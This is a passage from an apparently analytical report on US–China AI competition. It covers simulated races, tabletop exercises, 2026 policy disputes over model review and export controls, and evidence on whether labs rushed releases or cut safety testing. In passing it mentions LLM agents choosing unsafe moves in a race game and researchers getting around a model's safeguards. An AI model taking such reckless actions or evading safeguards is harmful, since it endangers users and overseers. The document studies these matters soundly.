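| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

The model took more risk when behind if it had no assigned attitude to risk, but more when ahead if it was assigned a risk-seeking one. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal comes from the same selection problem as in the human data, in which the most reckless players end up in front. A second model, GPT-5.4-nano, played Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position unless the researchers assigned it an attitude. Across all the models they tested this way, changing the attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any effect of position.

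Unsafe play did not rise steadily as competitors were added, though theory might suggest it would. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. This is a poor test of the theory, because each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues audited a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would affect the race only 22% of the time. They didn't run that audit on the seven models above, which may well do better. Simulations like these could show how particular AI agents behave in a race, but they are weak evidence of how the people who run labs would behave.

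### Tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises use more realistic players. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. This experience is useful for noticing recurring patterns, but it is not a controlled comparison of large capability gaps with small ones.

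The facilitators also shape the results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision is evidence of how people with policy experience might try to protect a lead, but the higher odds of an invasion are only the moderator's judgement.

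An exercise by the research organisation RAND addresses more directly how a rival's progress affects policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of one scenario in which participants advise the US president. The participants learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company, which believes it has already reached AGI, asks for government support.

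The participants reacted differently to the same news. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Reactions also depended on whether participants thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. This fits the theoretical idea that a gap's effect depends on how much each side minds losing, although Predd and colleagues describe the discussions without counting votes.

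Every group in that scenario faced the same Chinese deadline, so the exercise can't show how much a closer rival changes the groups' recommendations. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in the wider series over the past year, so RAND could test this fairly easily. It could tell half the groups in one scenario that China is a year from AGI and the other half that it is five years away, then compare their recommendations to estimate the effect.

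*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes another set of exercises, in which a capability gap closed partway through. In each of Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight rival with few safeguards appeared, and the government lost its leverage over the first model's developer.

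Shamir and colleagues list six priorities, including independent testing, reviews of cyberdefences and agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis. None of the six is about building AI faster, which is a small counterexample to the idea that officials always respond to a rival by wanting to race. But the officials' task was to manage a crisis, and they might have responded differently in a meeting about industrial policy.

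### From games to firms and states

The human experiment cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because every player had a rival and no comparison group played alone for the same rewards. Choosing Unsafe also paid more in every round, so some players may have chosen it for the money without thinking much about the race.

The £2 prize is another weakness because it gives people little reason to work out the odds. That might explain why they hardly reacted to the difference between 60% and 90%. Larger stakes could make players more careful about a setback or more desperate to win. Earlier research on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, often found more risk-taking when people had little chance of winning or when the winner took nearly everything. But the results also varied with the rules and with whether people had won or lost before.

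Managers, investors, boards and sometimes regulators influence a lab's decisions, and any of them could restrain a risky plan or demand a faster one. A player in an online experiment decides alone, within two minutes, and takes the risk by pressing a button marked UNSAFE. The label may discourage some players from pressing it, while the instructions, which describe a contest for "technological supremacy", may encourage others. Real safety decisions are seldom so clearly marked, and a manager who cuts a month of testing may sincerely believe that the remaining tests are enough.

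The biggest difference between the experiments and the real race, for this question, is that players could see the exact gap and their own accumulated risk after every round, while labs have to guess at both. After Kimi K3 came out, for example, informed estimates of China's lag ranged from weeks to six months. None of these studies hid the gap from some players, or misled them about it, to test whether belief alone changes behaviour.

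A version of the online race could test the effect of a mistaken belief in a narrow gap at little extra cost. The software would randomly give one player a lead of one or three steps, then show some pairs the true gap and others only a message that the race was close. Both players would lose their earnings in a disaster, just as a loss of control over AI might harm both labs. If leaders who were three steps ahead played Unsafe more often when told that the race was close, that would be direct evidence that such a belief can reduce safety.

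## How readings of the gap have been used in policy

Policy debates are a rougher test of whether belief in a narrow gap changes what people do. On 8 June 2026, David Sacks said in a television interview that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been President Trump's AI adviser until March and still had influence with him. He was arguing against "an FDA for AI", a system in which labs would need official approval before releasing a model, just as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug.

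His estimate was good, in line with CAISI's figure and Epoch AI's later scores, but the reasoning from it to the advice is weaker.

Suppose the government reviewed every new American model for 30 days and each release slipped by that much. The country would lose between a ninth and a sixth of the lead Sacks described, but only once. A lab that would have released models in January, May and September would release them in February, June and October, so its public lead would shrink by a month and then stay the same. The loss would grow only if the wait also slowed work on the next model, for instance by delaying revenue that the lab needs for chips. During the review, the lab's own staff could keep using the model.

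NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes Sacks's post of 2 June, which called the 30-day limit on reviews in Trump's new executive order a "game changer" because labs could comply "without delaying new model releases". So "every month counts" was an argument against a longer or compulsory review, not against the order Trump had signed six days earlier.

### The order Trump postponed

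Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May. Officials alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that company executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony on 21 May when Trump called it off.

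Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also called the lead "very substantial". Eighteen days later, Sacks also argued for light regulation, but his reason was that the lead was short.

Sacks had telephoned Trump before the cancellation. According to Politico, as summarised by Kahn, he warned that a voluntary review would work like a licensing system and slow releases, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Press reports also described calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies trailed the leading labs. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Musk denied lobbying against the order and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the most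 to lose if a review slowed the leaders, had both indicated that they favoured it.

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, finds it nearly identical to the shelved version, except that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. The Jakarta Post reports that companies had pushed for 14 days. Both versions rule out compulsory licensing.

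WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives the fullest account of the reversal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't delay forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Trump agreed once he felt enough of the industry accepted a 30-day period.

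This is the best-documented case of the lead affecting a decision. The president gave it as his reason on the day he changed course, and the revised order allowed 60 fewer days for testing. But the lead can't explain everything, since it was the same size on 2 June as on 21 May. Even without Chinese rivals, the companies would have had a commercial reason to want a short review.

The signed order may delay a model's public release longer than most news reports suggested. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, describes a review of up to a month before public release. But in the order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got Fable 5,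 so a lab that followed the same plan under the order would show the government its model about three months before general release.

### Federal delays in June and July

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on voluntary review |
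| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 25 June | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its controls, and access returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |
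| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreigners, wherever they lived, without a licence. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, Dawn reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the letter was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

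In this case, rivalry with China was a reason to slow a release. A country benefits less from a lead in hacking if its rivals can use the leading model, so an official who cares about the lead may want to restrict access to the model when Sacks would want to release it.

Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only "minor" security flaws and that other public models could also find them. This argument also relied on a small gap, but one between competing products. If users can get the same help elsewhere, suspending one model protects nobody. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

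When officials eased the restrictions, they mentioned American leadership only in general terms. According to Fortune (2026), a Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Lutnick said the approval of Fable 5 would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Neither statement includes an estimate of the gap or names a Chinese model.

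*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) lists the security terms that accompanied the return: Anthropic would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, assign research teams to government priorities, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards.

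Kimi K3 can't have influenced any of this, because Moonshot announced it two weeks after Fable 5 returned. GLM-5.2 could have, since it appeared four days into the suspension. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that in the last days of June, Sacks warned that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". It also mentioned two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had supposedly caught up with the best American ones at hacking, though UK AISI's tests in July put them four to seven months behind. So officials were hearing the narrow gap used as an argument against the controls before they lifted them, but they had been negotiating with Anthropic almost daily since the controls began, and had already let some organisations use Mythos 5 again.

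OpenAI's delay was similar. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners while officials worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI said a staggered release was not its preferred approach. At the general release on 9 July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

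It is unclear how voluntary this was. In *Scoop* (2026), a White House official told Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light", because OpenAI didn't need one. But Anthropic had just lost access to its own market under threat of criminal penalties, so OpenAI might reasonably have treated a request as an instruction.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the general public about two weeks after the request became known. Neither delay would have used up much of a six-to-nine-month lead. The uncertainty may have done more harm than the delays. The investor Mark Pincus, who has stakes in both companies, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

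### Kimi K3 and the case against pre-approval

The day after Kimi K3's launch, Sacks called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had taken first place on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard and was near the frontier on other tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He wrote that America, meanwhile, was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, which he called "how you lose the AI race."

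The June restrictions can't have done much to produce the gap Sacks was describing. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on sale when Kimi K3 came out, so neither delay affected the comparison that day. Policy may also have had a less direct effect if, as scaling01 suspected, unclear release rules were making OpenAI and Anthropic hold back stronger models. In that case Sacks would have been right that policy was slowing American labs down, but the ranking would have overstated China's progress.

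Sacks was also responding to Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had asked for a law that would let the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. He replied that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". Kimi K3 fit his argument because Moonshot had not submitted it for the White House's voluntary review, but there may have been no working review to submit it to. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the review, and in late June OpenAI executives said it did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

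Even a finished American review could not stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model's weights. This weakens the case for a review more when the gap is small. While American labs are ahead, a dangerous ability will probably appear in an American model first, and a review gives defenders some warning before anyone outside the lab can use it. At the lag that UK AISI measured, the warning would be useful but short. If Chinese labs drew level, they could release the same ability while American labs were still testing theirs, and the review would give much less protection. Sacks's argument would therefore be strong at parity, but Kimi K3 was not close to parity in the July tests of its hacking ability.

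A week after calling Kimi K3 concerning, Sacks wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that America would continue to win as long as it avoided "unnecessary rules", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides over*. His forecast had become more optimistic, but his advice hadn't changed. The two posts are compatible if he thinks America could lose its lead only by imposing unnecessary rules on itself, but in that case his advice doesn't depend on how far behind Kimi K3 was.

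### Banning Chinese models

Other people in Washington used the same model to argue for new restrictions. Axios reported on 20 July that parts of the administration had already tried to bring in de facto bans on foreign open-weight models, and that Kimi K3 had revived the effort. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays that report and cites Chinese experts' view that a ban would expose American weakness without halting China's progress. Bessent threatened sanctions the same week. In public, officials argued their case mainly by accusing Moonshot of having distilled an American model.

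On 22 July, 179 startups wrote to the administration opposing a ban on Chinese models, which they said would "function as a tax on intelligence". Many American companies were building products on these models because they were cheap and good enough. A narrower gap therefore increased both the demand for a ban and the harm it would do to American businesses, few of which would have been affected when Chinese models were much worse.

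A ban would also do little to change the capability gap. It might reduce a Chinese lab's foreign income and the feedback it gets from users, but the lab could still train its next model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July. Anyone could therefore download them before the US government made any decision. In October a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, which suggests that no effective ban was in place by then.

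### Chip controls

Chip restrictions target the gap more directly, because they limit how much computing a follower can use. The United States introduced its first controls on advanced chips in October 2022. At the time, some experts put its lead at three years or more, according to Chow. The United States was still adding controls in late 2026, when the measured lead was well under a year, so it has evidently found reasons for them with both a long lead and a short one.

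People also read the narrowing since 2022 in opposite ways, concluding either that the controls failed, because Chinese labs came close to the frontier anyway, or that the controls leaked and need tightening. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues instead that controls on training chips do not address another Chinese advantage, the data that factories and robots generate as companies deploy AI. Cheap open models need less computing to run, so this advantage could grow even if the controls succeed.

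Luong writes that the gap "narrowed dramatically in 2025", but on Epoch AI's scores the gap in points shrank only slightly that year and the lag in months grew. The narrowing is clearer on the Artificial Analysis index. Luong notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on it, and that Kimi cost a quarter as much. A member of Congress who read only that comparison would think the lead was gone by January 2026.

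Judging whether controls work requires knowing how large the gap would have been without them. Luong gives public estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both 2025 models, so Grok 4 used about 33 times as much computing. The present gap is consistent with two explanations. A country that stays within several months of the frontier with so much less computing might be well ahead if it had equal access, in which case the controls have achieved a lot. Or its labs might have found that extra computing brings little, in which case the controls have achieved less than their supporters hope.

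Stan reports that the White House's allegation about Moonshot's use of Nvidia chips in Thailand gave supporters of tighter controls a specific complaint, although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Four months later, on 19 November, a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule deals with the kind of overseas access the White House had described.

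Given that sequence, Kimi K3 could plausibly have influenced the rule, but the alleged loophole may have mattered more than the model's ranking. By November the American lead was growing again, but pressure for controls did not ease. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval. Controls should have seemed less urgent by then if a shrinking lead had been the main reason for them.

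### China's export controls

China also began to consider new restrictions after Kimi K3. On 22 July, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Beijing might tighten export controls on AI and chip technology and restrict foreign purchases of advanced startups. A country that is behind has little technology the leader would want to take, but it has more to protect as it approaches the frontier. A narrow gap can therefore make it more protective of its technology.

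The draft that followed on 16 October listed 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites or apps. It would also exempt technology already made public through open releases or papers, and offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. The rules therefore seem unlikely to end the release of open-weight models like Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry said that preventing misuse was one of its aims and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

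Chinese leaders have not presented their policy mainly as a race to the frontier. Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI development in July, as Washington was accusing Chinese labs of copying. Luong describes a State Council plan of August 2025, the "AI+ Initiative", which organises Chinese policy around widespread use of AI across the economy. Luong leaves open whether this focus on adoption is a real preference or a way of making the best of scarce chips. At parity, a government that prefers adoption would have little reason to hurry, but one that had been short of chips might start racing once it had enough.

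### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Near-parity could also be a reason to negotiate, since in some race models two evenly matched competitors can slow down together. There is little sign that near-parity led to the talks of autumn 2026. WIRED reported in early June that Bessent wanted to explore a cross-border framework with China, similar to the American review, and had been waiting for the administration to settle its domestic policy. That was six weeks before Kimi K3 was released, and American officials mostly believed at the time that they had a lead of six months or more.

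The talks then went ahead as the gap widened at some times and narrowed at others. Axios reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

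The two sides' statements were about control, but Trump did bring up the gap in early November. Reuters reported that he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China. This is a condition for restraint more than a reason for it, and a joint agreement could meet that condition if it slowed both countries equally. The fear of falling behind, which had been used in May to argue against acting alone, was now an argument for a joint agreement.

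### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

Several of these arguments start from similar readings and end in different places:

| Reading of the gap | Who used it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead is "very substantial" | Trump, May | Postpone the review order |
| The lead is six to nine months | Sacks, June | Avoid an "FDA for AI" |
| Kimi K3 is at or near the frontier | Sacks, July | Stop the push for pre-approval |
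| Kimi K3 is at or near the frontier | Parts of the administration, July | Restrict Chinese models |
| Chinese models are good enough to build on | Startups, July | Keep them available |

Each of these conclusions depends on a belief about what the policy would do, as well as on the size of the gap. Sacks thinks reviews slow American labs and bring little benefit. Supporters of a ban think Chinese models are dangerous or unfairly made, and the startups think competition keeps prices down. Agreeing on how many months the gap is would not settle these disagreements.

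A reading of the gap changed a decision if a different reading would have led to a different choice. Sacks gave the same advice when he thought the lead was short, when Kimi K3 alarmed him and when he thought others were panicking, so he probably used the readings to support a position he already held. The officials who wanted to ban Chinese models had tried before Kimi K3. Its release gave them a better moment to try again, so it affected only the timing of their effort.

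Trump's decision in May is harder to classify. He had been ready to sign, and at least publicly, he said he stopped because he feared losing the lead. That fear required only a claim that testing would slow American labs down, not a narrow gap or a new measurement of it. Within two weeks he had accepted the testing but cut the time the government had to do it to a third.

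## Whether labs released sooner or tested less

Labs rarely announce that they have cut a test or moved a launch, so outsiders rely mostly on release dates, leaks and executives' remarks. The best evidence concerns OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, reacted openly to two rival models, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 3.

### Release dates

The table shows when the main developers released their leading models. It leaves out most cheaper versions, specialised coding models and models available only to selected users, such as Mythos Preview.

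| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) | DeepSeek R1 (20 Jan) |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | o3 (16 Apr) | Opus 4 (22 May) | – | DeepSeek R1 update (28 May) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug) | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep) | – | Kimi K2 (11 Jul), DeepSeek V3.1 (21 Aug) |
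| Oct–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Kimi K2 Thinking (6 Nov), DeepSeek V3.2 (1 Dec) |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) | Kimi K2.5 (late Jan) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Opus 4.7 (Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun) | – | DeepSeek V4 (Apr), GLM-5.2 (16 Jun) |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep) | Opus 5 (late Jul), Fable 5.1 (early Sep), Opus 5.5 (22 Sep) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug) | Kimi K3 (16 Jul), GLM-5.3 (Aug) |
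| Oct–early Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-Nov) | Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (Oct) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Oct) |

OpenAI did not speed up on this measure. Its releases averaged 63 days apart from o3-mini to GPT-5.2, and about 68 days apart from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* says the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace.

Anthropic sped up its releases from an average of one every 68 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 to one every 44 days between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2. Most of the change came after June 2026, when it began selling Fable as a second line above Opus. Before that, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, it averaged one release every 62 days. The gaps between Fable releases were about twelve weeks and then ten.

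Google released Gemini 3 Pro 238 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 93 days after that. Gemini 4 Argon came more than seven months later, although the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash had already passed 3.1 Pro on the ECI in August.

The market seems to move faster than these intervals suggest because companies now sell more kinds of model. Sankrityayan (2026), in *July 2026 AI Releases*, calls that July the busiest month yet for frontier releases, but also describes companies competing to offer the right model at the right price for each kind of work. According to the release tracker Evertune, Anthropic released the first model in its 5.5 family on 22 September, and OpenAI released a cheaper version of GPT-6 Astra the same day. A cheaper version of an existing model adds to the number of releases without advancing the frontier.

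### Why clusters prove little

Labs often release models close together. *AI Model Tracker* lists new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within 16 days in February and March 2026. Learn Prompting's *New Models From Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI, and an AGI Claim* (2026) reports that all three released models in one week that September. The timing alone does not show that the companies were responding to one another.

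But with this many releases, some will be close together by chance. In 2025, two of OpenAI's six releases in the table came within a week of one of Anthropic's five. GPT-4.5 followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by three days, and GPT-5 followed Opus 4.1 by two. If OpenAI's dates had been random, each release would have had about a 19% chance of falling that close, and the chance of two or more doing so would have been about one in three. Labs also share some reasons to choose the same weeks, such as avoiding holidays.

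A lab can't build a large model in a week, so if it releases one soon after a rival does, the model must have been nearly ready. The rival's release could have affected only the launch date, the last stage of testing or the features that came with the model. To tell whether the lab changed the date, we would need to know its original plan.

Competition can also delay a release. Learn Prompting guessed in September that Google was holding back its next Pro model until it could beat Fable and Astra. A lab that cares about headlines may prefer to launch later if that lets its model rank first.

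### OpenAI's response to DeepSeek R1

When R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, Altman called it impressive, welcomed the competition and wrote, "We will pull up some releases" (quoted by BGR). A lab could hardly say more directly that a rival's model had made it hurry.

OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January, eleven days after R1, is the obvious candidate for a release that R1 sped up, but it arrived on schedule. OpenAI had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1, Altman announced that the company had finalised a version and would launch it in about two weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. In the same announcement he thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested it, so R1 can't have cut their work short.

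Another release Altman may well have meant is deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI launched it days after o3-mini, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. But we don't know of an earlier planned date, so we can't tell whether OpenAI moved the launch or by how much.

R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI gave its users. Unlike o1, o3-mini showed some of its reasoning, as R1 did. thezvi thinks R1 forced other labs to show reasoning and to release various models and features sooner. Altman told users in a question-and-answer session that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", and that it had been on the wrong side of history about open models (Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*). OpenAI released open-weight models that August.

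Even that change had several causes. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models. Fortune added that the narrowing gap between OpenAI and its competitors had made a fully closed approach harder to justify.

### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It took the lead on the ECI, so this time OpenAI really had fallen behind. On 1 December, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the memo called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT.

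*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code red was to last eight weeks. The company postponed advertising, more online shopping features and, to a lesser extent, agents, to concentrate on ChatGPT and the models behind it. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and an image generator on 16 December, and planned another large update for late January. OpenAI had declared earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

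Accounts differ on whether the memo brought GPT-5.2 forward. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December and moved it up to the 9th, according to Sun (2025). But OpenAI executives said it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", as quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025).

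Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI had worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, and some customers had been trying it for several weeks, so a version must have existed before the memo. Executives could still have moved the launch of a nearly finished model by days or weeks. If The Verge was right about the original plan, they moved it by less than three weeks.

It also had no lasting effect on OpenAI's release pace. GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.4 came 84 days after GPT-5.2. Bringing one launch forward shortens the interval before it and lengthens the one after, unless the lab also learns to build models faster.

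The public evidence doesn't show that safety work suffered. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a delay to improve the model. Simo said that OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 was better on measures such as self-harm and emotional reliance. Those claims are about the finished product, and we would need the test plan from before the memo to know whether the new date displaced any tests.

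The several weeks that customers spent with GPT-5.2 don't settle this either. Kahn names Harvey, Notion, Box, Shopify and Zoom among those customers, and they reported on how well the model used tools and wrote code. A company checking whether a model can handle its documents is unlikely to discover that it can also help someone make a biological weapon.

Postponing agents may have reduced risk, because they act on a user's behalf and can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions. The sprint on ChatGPT is therefore a mixed case of deployment pressure, since it made OpenAI hurry one product and delay a riskier one.

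### After Kimi K3

No leading American lab is known to have cited Kimi K3 as a reason for releasing a model sooner. Anthropic's Opus 5 was available within eleven days of K3's launch, too soon for Anthropic to have built it in response. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra followed about seven weeks after K3. That was enough time to change a launch date, but the companies' original plans are not public.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have rushed its training that summer. *GPT 6*, an independent tracker's page, puts the end of GPT-6 Astra's initial training in about July and records a pause in its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, from 14 to 28 August. If those dates are right, Astra was still unfinished when K3 came out, although scaling01 had presumed it was finished but unreleased. OpenAI also gave Astra to selected customers before releasing it broadly. Constellation Research calls Astra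 OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability.

K3 could still change how labs think about holding models back. In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, mtslive argues that two months of restricted access made sense when open models were at least six months behind. If everyone will have the capability in two months anyway, withholding it may mainly deprive defenders who are not on the list of approved companies.

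That is a reasonable argument for giving more defenders early access. It is a weaker argument for general release, because attackers would also get the model sooner and because K3 in particular was well behind the best American models at hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to restrict their most dangerous capabilities in the following months, which doesn't suggest that they accepted the argument for general release.

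Moonshot was less visibly cautious than the labs it was trying to catch. thezvi found that its technical post on K3 contained almost nothing about risks or ways to reduce them, and quoted users who found no safeguards in biology or hacking. This fits the theory that labs that are behind take less care over safety. But Moonshot also faces different laws and customers, and it told investors after the launch that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

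### Months of testing or days

The strongest report that competition reduced testing appeared in the Financial Times on 10 April 2025, before Kimi K3 and Gemini 3. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had only days to evaluate new models instead of the usual several months (JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4. One person who was testing its models at the time of the report called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

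The sources' explanation was that OpenAI wanted to release faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. All three are American, so this is evidence about rivalry between American labs. It is weak evidence on whether R1, released eleven weeks earlier, added to the pressure.

Two of the complaints were about how models were tested. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, for example, included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model. If a lab keeps training after the tests, it releases a model that nobody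 has tested in its final form.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No common standard required fine-tuning tests, and OpenAI said it followed best practices and was open about its methods.

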